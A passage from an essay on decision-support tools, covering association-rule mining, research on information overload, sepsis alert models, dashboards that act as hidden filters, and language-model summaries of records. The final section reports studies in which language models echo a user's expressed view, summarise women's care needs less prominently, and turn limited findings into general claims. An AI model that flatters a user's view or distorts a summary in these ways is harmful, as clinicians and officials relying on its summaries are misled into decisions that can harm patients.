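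Newer methods produce shorter lists of rules. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026) use models already trained on many other tables. Their software estimates the probability of Y given X with such a model, and keeps the rule "if X, then Y" when the estimate is at least 80%. It also drops combinations that the model estimates to be unlikely.

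On five data sets of 300 to 8,000 rows, a standard search with a minimum support of 10% returned 35,376 rules on average. Of the three models, the one that returned the fewest rules averaged 5,177, which would take about 14 hours to read at ten seconds per rule. On five medical data sets with about 100 rows each, the models returned between 286 and 378 rules on average, which is still more rules than patients.

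Shorter lists were somewhat less accurate on the larger data sets. When Karabulut and colleagues used the rules to classify new cases, the new model with the fewest rules reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the best standard search, which needed about ten times as many rules. On the small data sets, the best of the new models did slightly better than the standard search. But classification accuracy doesn't measure whether the shorter lists left out a rule that a doctor would have wanted to see.

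### When more information makes decisions worse

Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process and makes worse decisions as a result. Russell Ackoff, a management scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967) that most managers suffer less from a lack of relevant information than from an excess of irrelevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages that was sent to managers, and he estimated that he received 43 hours of unsolicited reading a week. He therefore thought that a good system should mainly filter and condense information.

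Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) contains the best-known statement of the problem: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". By the practical test he drew from this, a computer reduces the demands on its users' attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

*The Concept of Information Overload* (Eppler and Mengis, 2004) reviews 30 years of literature on overload from management, marketing, accounting and information systems. The usual picture in this literature is an upside-down U-shaped curve, in which decisions improve as people get more information, up to a point, and then get worse.

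The falling half of the curve is harder to demonstrate than the rising half, which is easy to believe. Ackoff's own experiment did not find a decline. He and his colleagues took eight articles from his field, four that experts considered above average and four below. Writers cut each article to two thirds and to one third of its length by removing words, and wrote an abstract. Each student then read one version and took an exam.

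Students scored about equally well on all three lengths of both the good and the poor articles. Those who read only the abstract did worse on the good articles and better on the poor ones. Ackoff took this as evidence that writers can condense most documents without loss. But students with the full text did not score lower than those with a third of it, as they should have if length itself did harm. Only two students read each version of each article, which Ackoff admitted was too few for general conclusions.

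Paul Slovic's 1973 study of horse-race handicappers, *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy*, also tested the effect of more information. Eight experienced handicappers predicted the results of past races from 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts about each horse. As they received more facts, their average accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence rose. That added confidence could matter a great deal if a tool later disagreed with them.

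Shopping experiments produced a dispute about information overload. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974), Jacoby, Speller and Kohn concluded that shoppers chose less well when they had more information. J. Edward Russo, who later studied fault trees, re-examined their results the same year in *More Information Is Better*. One difficulty with such experiments is that adding brands also makes the best one harder to pick by chance. Someone choosing at random finds the best of four brands 25% of the time but the best of 12 only 8% of the time, so accuracy can fall without any overload.

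More information can also do harm even when people are able to process it. Ackoff describes a department store in which a sales manager set prices and a buyer purchased the stock. The sales manager requested too much stock to avoid running out, and the buyer, who knew this, bought less. Each then adjusted to the other's latest move. With perfect communication, according to Ackoff, they would have ended up buying and selling nothing, so the store forbade them to communicate.

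There is therefore good evidence that additional information often fails to help, but it is much less certain that the amount alone makes decisions worse. In practice, this probably depends on how much time people have. The handicappers could study all 40 facts, whereas a doctor with eight patients waiting may read the first page of a record and miss what is on the ninth.

Ackoff's remedies partly return to fixed paths. He advised designers to find out how well managers can use the information they need. Where a decision is too complex for them, he wanted the system to provide decision rules or feedback on past results. He described an oil company whose marketing managers named almost 70 factors that might predict sales at a service station. Researchers added about half that number and found that some 35 of the total were statistically significant. Another team then predicted sales better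 from traffic flow alone. In Ackoff's view, managers ask for everything when they don't understand what they are trying to control, and nobody can specify what information a decision needs until someone has built and tested a model of it.

### Flagged patients, similar patients and dashboards

Sepsis warnings are a clinical example of software that searches more data than any nurse could read. The Epic Sepsis Model repeatedly calculates a score from each patient's record. Wong and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) found that, when a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

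Even a complicated model ends in a single fixed branch, where the software displays an alert if the score reaches the cut-off and nothing if it does not. A lower cut-off would catch more cases and flag even more patients. The nurse sees only the alert, while whoever sets the cut-off decides how to balance missed cases against wasted attention.

Epic later revised the model, and newer systems, such as TREWS, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, have had better results. In *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis*, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate among flagged patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But response times were not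 randomised, and clinicians may have been slower with patients whose sepsis was hard to recognise or who had other serious problems.

Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival*, compared periods before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a system called COMPOSER. The death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, though a comparison over time can't rule out other improvements in care as the cause. COMPOSER gives no score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which is close to what Lehner and colleagues had proposed in 1989.

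A doctor can also search the records herself. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes a 13-year-old girl at Stanford with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Her doctors feared a blood clot, but drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and they found no answer in the literature or among their colleagues. The doctors searched the hospital's records of 98 children with lupus and found that ten had developed clots, and that some of the girl's complications were more common among those ten. The search took less than four hours, and they then gave her a drug to prevent clots.

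Data mining's main advantage over a written tree is that the doctors could choose their own question when no fixed path covered the case. But ten clots are few, and a doctor who compared 20 unrelated characteristics at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by chance. The girl's doctors also had to decide which patients counted as similar. If they had matched on ten yes-or-no characteristics, there would have been 1,024 possible combinations for only 98 children, and probably none of them would have matched her exactly.

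On-demand analysis also depends on doctors asking for it, and advice that clinicians had to request had much less effect in the trials that Van de Velde and colleagues reviewed.

Business dashboards constantly show managers a few figures. Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, cite earlier work which found that the chosen figures can leave out important information and that how they are displayed can bias judgement. How the dashboard groups the data can even reverse a comparison. In an example from *Association Analysis*, 55% of customers who bought a high-definition television also bought an exercise machine, compared with 45% of those who didn't. Among students, the figures are 10% and 11.8%, and among working adults they are 57.7% and 58.1%. Within each group, television buyers are slightly less likely to buy the machine. They look more likely overall because most of them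 are working adults, who buy more of both products. A manager who sees only the combined figures would probably advertise exercise machines to the wrong people.

### Filters as hidden paths

Filters, rankings and summaries reduce information overload by selecting what the user sees. This brings back the influence that data mining was supposed to remove, in a form that is harder to notice. A doctor using a fixed decision tree knows that someone else chose the questions, but a manager reading a dashboard may not realise that it shows only a selection of the information about the business.

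The test for predetermination applies to the filter's selection as it does to a recommendation. Suppose a nurse has time to check ten of 200 patients in a shift and takes the first ten on a ranked list, so her override rate is zero whichever model produces the list. If two equally accurate models agree on only six of the ten names, the choice of model determines whether the other eight patients, four from each model's top ten, get checked.

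One good objection to this argument is that raw data steer people as well. Items on the first page of a 600-page stock report get more attention than items on page 400, although no one intended that. In Silver's terms, removing the filter replaces deliberate guidance with inadvertent guidance, which may be worse. Another objection is that a filter restricts its users less than a fixed path if they can change it. A manager who can split the television figures by type of customer can find the mistake if she thinks to look.

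Not every omission matters. If writers can remove two thirds of an article without affecting what readers learn, a good condensation may leave the decision unchanged. The argument therefore doesn't prove that filters strongly influence decisions, but it does mean that an organisation can't assume a tool leaves people free just because it contains no questions or recommendations.

When everyone uses the same filter, their mistakes also become more alike. Atwell and Twyman explain this with a theorem which states that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates.

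| | Forecasts | Average | Members' mean squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses different figures | 80, 100, 126 | 102 | 358.7 | 354.7 | 4 |
| All use the same dashboard | 108, 110, 112 | 110 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |

The dashboard makes the managers more accurate on average but makes their joint forecast much worse, because they all err in the same direction.

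Atwell and Twyman tested what happens when people choose their own aids. In one experiment, 947 people predicted the American inflation rate, and in the other, 1,198 estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. Groups whose members chose among several aids were more accurate than groups to which the researchers had assigned the same aids at random. The advantage came from people picking different aids, which made their errors partly cancel out, rather than from picking the best one. A company could use this by offering several views of its data and averaging the forecasts. This is less useful to a doctor who signs alone, because her decision isn't averaged with anyone else's.

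### Summaries written by language models

Large language models seem to offer a way around information overload, because a doctor can ask a question and get a short answer from a long record. In *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, Eigner and Händler (2024) find a use for such models in each of Simon's three phases of a decision. A model can define the problem and extract the key details, then propose criteria and alternatives, and finally compare the options. It can therefore predetermine a decision in all three of the ways a tool can, by supplying the facts, the options and the recommendation. Eigner and Händler also warn that models tend to repeat the view a user has already expressed. A doctor who asks for evidence of heart failure may get a summary that makes heart failure look likelier than the record does.

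A summary still leaves information out, and what it leaves out can differ between people with the same needs. Sam Rickman tested this in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025). He took the care records of 617 people from an English local authority, made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed, and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma model described health problems more prominently when the record was about a man, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that used Gemma's summaries to allocate care might give a woman less help than a man with the same needs, and the official who signed the decision would have no reason to suspect it. The study did not measure what officials would have decided.

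Language models can also drop qualifications when they summarize research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of summaries from ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such claims. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. The lost qualification may be the most important part for a doctor. If a trial excluded patients with kidney disease and the summary omits this, she can't tell from it that the result may not apply to her patient.

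People leave things out too, so the fair comparison is with human summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated them about equally good overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete, and contained more errors on average (2.9 against 1.8). Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and newer ones may do better. But even a model that made no false statements would have to select which five facts out of 500 to include.

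To measure how much summaries influence decisions, researchers could randomly assign clinicians different accurate summaries of the same record and compare what they decide. This would be easier to justify than an experiment that gives wrong advice, since every summary would be true. Clinicians who checked every sentence against the record would also find nothing wrong, unlike in experiments where researchers plant errors in a model's diagnosis.

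### What a written tree offers

The great advantage of a written tree is that people can inspect all of it before anyone uses it. A committee can review the stomach-protection tree's recommendations for all eight kinds of patient in a few minutes and change one if members disagree with it. If a patient later complains, the hospital can check which answers led to the result and whether the same answers would produce it again.

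Nobody can list all the summaries that a language model might write, because they depend on the full text of each record and the wording of the request, so a hospital can only test a sample. Rickman's method of changing one detail and comparing the results is a good way to do this, but it finds only the kinds of bias that somebody thinks to test for. The hospital would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

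Inspecting a decision tree is a much better way to find problems in what it contains than to notice what it lacks. People who saw a fault tree with missing branches noticed little of what was missing, and a committee may well approve a tree that lacks a question about blood thinners. Data mining is good at finding such omissions. A hospital could search its records for patients who followed the tree's advice but still came to harm, and look for what they had in common.

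Specialists could do this work away from the ward, with time to deal with a long list. Hämäläinen and Webb describe two-stage procedures in which the analyst selects a limited set of candidate patterns and then tests them statistically. If the hospital explored half of its records and tested the best 50 patterns on the other half, it would expect at most two or three to pass by chance at the 5% level. The committee could examine the patterns that passed and add a question to the tree if one of them made medical sense. The doctor would still follow a fixed path, but someone would have compared it with what happened to earlier patients.

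Even a simple rule is no safeguard if no one checks it. Ackoff visited a company division that had spent about $2 million on a computerised stock system and wanted to replace it with one several times as expensive. The program was supposed to reorder a part when its stock fell to a set level. Ackoff began to plot the stock of about 30 overstocked parts over time on graph paper. For more than half of them, the program was using the maximum stock level as the reorder level, so it ordered more when stock was already at its maximum. The system had run for about a year and was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual method it replaced. According to Ackoff, the managers could have asked the same obvious questions he did, but felt they weren't competent to do so.
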